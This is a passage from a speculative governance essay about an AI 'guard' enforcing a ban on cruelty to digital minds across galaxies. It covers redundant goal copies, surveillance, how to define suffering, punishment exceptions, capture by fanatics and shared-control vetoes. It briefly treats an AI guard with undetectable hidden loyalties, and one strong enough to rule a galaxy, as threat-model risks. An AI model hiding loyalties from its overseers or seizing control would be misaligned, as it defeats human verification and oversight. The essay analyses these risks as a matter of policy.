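The guard would have to keep working for an extremely long time. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that this is technically possible. Someone could store digital copies of an AI system's goals in many places and repair any copy that changed. They concluded that institutions run by such systems could probably pursue a fixed set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

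Copies protect well against random errors. If 11 copies each have an independent 1% chance of being corrupted between two checks, the chance that at least six are corrupted at once is about 4 in 10 billion. But copies don't protect against a flaw in the original design, because all 11 would share it.

If an AI guard enforced the ban inside a holding, the most serious weakness would probably be that nobody can yet examine an advanced AI system and prove that it has no hidden loyalties. *Law-Following AI 3* argues that states will be reluctant to sign agreements about space or digital minds if the other side can't show that its own AI agents will comply. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, proposes a ban on superintelligent AI and likewise says that the treaty's stability depends on verification. The holding's owner might also have better AI than the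 guard by the time they came into conflict, unless the guard could improve without changing its goals.

The guard would also not stop probes that left without it, so licensed settlers would have to reach each galaxy before any fugitive did.

### Who can suffer, and what counts as cruelty

A guard that checks every large program is a form of mass surveillance. For people who live as digital minds, it could mean that a machine reads their thoughts. Designers could limit the intrusion by having the guard delete what it reads and report only violations. But someone who gained control of the guard could remove those limits and use it to search for dissent.

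Checking programs for suffering would be useless without a way to recognise it. Scientists disagree about what makes a brain conscious, so they have no agreed test for whether a computer is. If the guard stopped only programs that definitely suffered, it might never stop any, but stopping every program that might conceivably suffer could prevent an enormous amount of happiness.

Lawmakers have sometimes protected animals without being certain that they can suffer. In 2021 a review led by the philosopher Jonathan Birch found strong evidence that octopuses and crabs can suffer, and Britain's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act of 2022 covers both. But Birch's team could study living animals that share some of our evolutionary history, whereas a program could imitate every sign of pain without feeling any, or feel pain without showing it.

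People would also disagree about what to forbid. Most people might reject a ban on causing severe suffering, because it might outlaw animal farming as most countries practise it. A ban on inflicting suffering for its own sake would be easier to accept, but it would let an owner make digital minds work in misery for profit.

Punishment would be the hardest exception to keep out of a ban on cruelty. The Convention against Torture allows no excuse for torture, not even war, but its definition leaves out pain caused only by "lawful sanctions". A fanatic who ruled a galaxy could write eternal torment into his criminal code, and the survey about creating hell suggests that some voters might support such an exception. To protect victims from retributivists, a ban would have to limit how severely anyone could be punished, however guilty.

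The parties might also want to correct the list as they learned more about minds. Making it impossible to change could make a mistake permanent, but if they let a majority back home change it, a later majority could remove the protections. That change would reach Andromeda 2.5 million years after the vote.

### If fanatics take over the enforcer

An organisation that could stop cruelty in every galaxy would be very attractive to people who want power on that scale. Forethought thinks that the people most likely to become global dictators are more likely than average to be sadists, narcissists or psychopaths.

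Suppose cruel people would hold 1% of all resources without an enforcer. A perfect enforcer would reduce their share to zero, but if they captured it, they would get everything. Their expected share with an enforcer therefore equals the chance of capture, so the enforcer makes things worse on average if that chance is above 1%. If cruel people would otherwise hold 9%, the threshold rises to 9%.

A guard that can only stop programs is much safer than an army. Someone who captured it could shut down other people's projects and so waste their galaxies, but could not use it to torture anyone there. The guard would have to stay that limited, though, and one strong enough to hold a galaxy against its owner might be strong enough to rule it.

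Dividing control among several powers also makes capture harder, but it can stop them from acting, as the vetoes over Syria did. Suppose each of five powers, independently of the others, has an 80% chance of supporting action against real cruelty and a 5% chance of falling to fanatics.

| Powers needed to act | Chance of acting against real cruelty | Chance that fanatics gain control |
|---|---|---|
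| Any one | 99.97% | 23% |
| Any three | 94% | 0.1% |
| All five | 33% | 0.00003% |

Requiring three of the five weakens enforcement slightly but improves safety a lot. Safety would improve less if the five powers were not independent, for instance if they all bought their AI from the same company or if one ideology spread through all of them.
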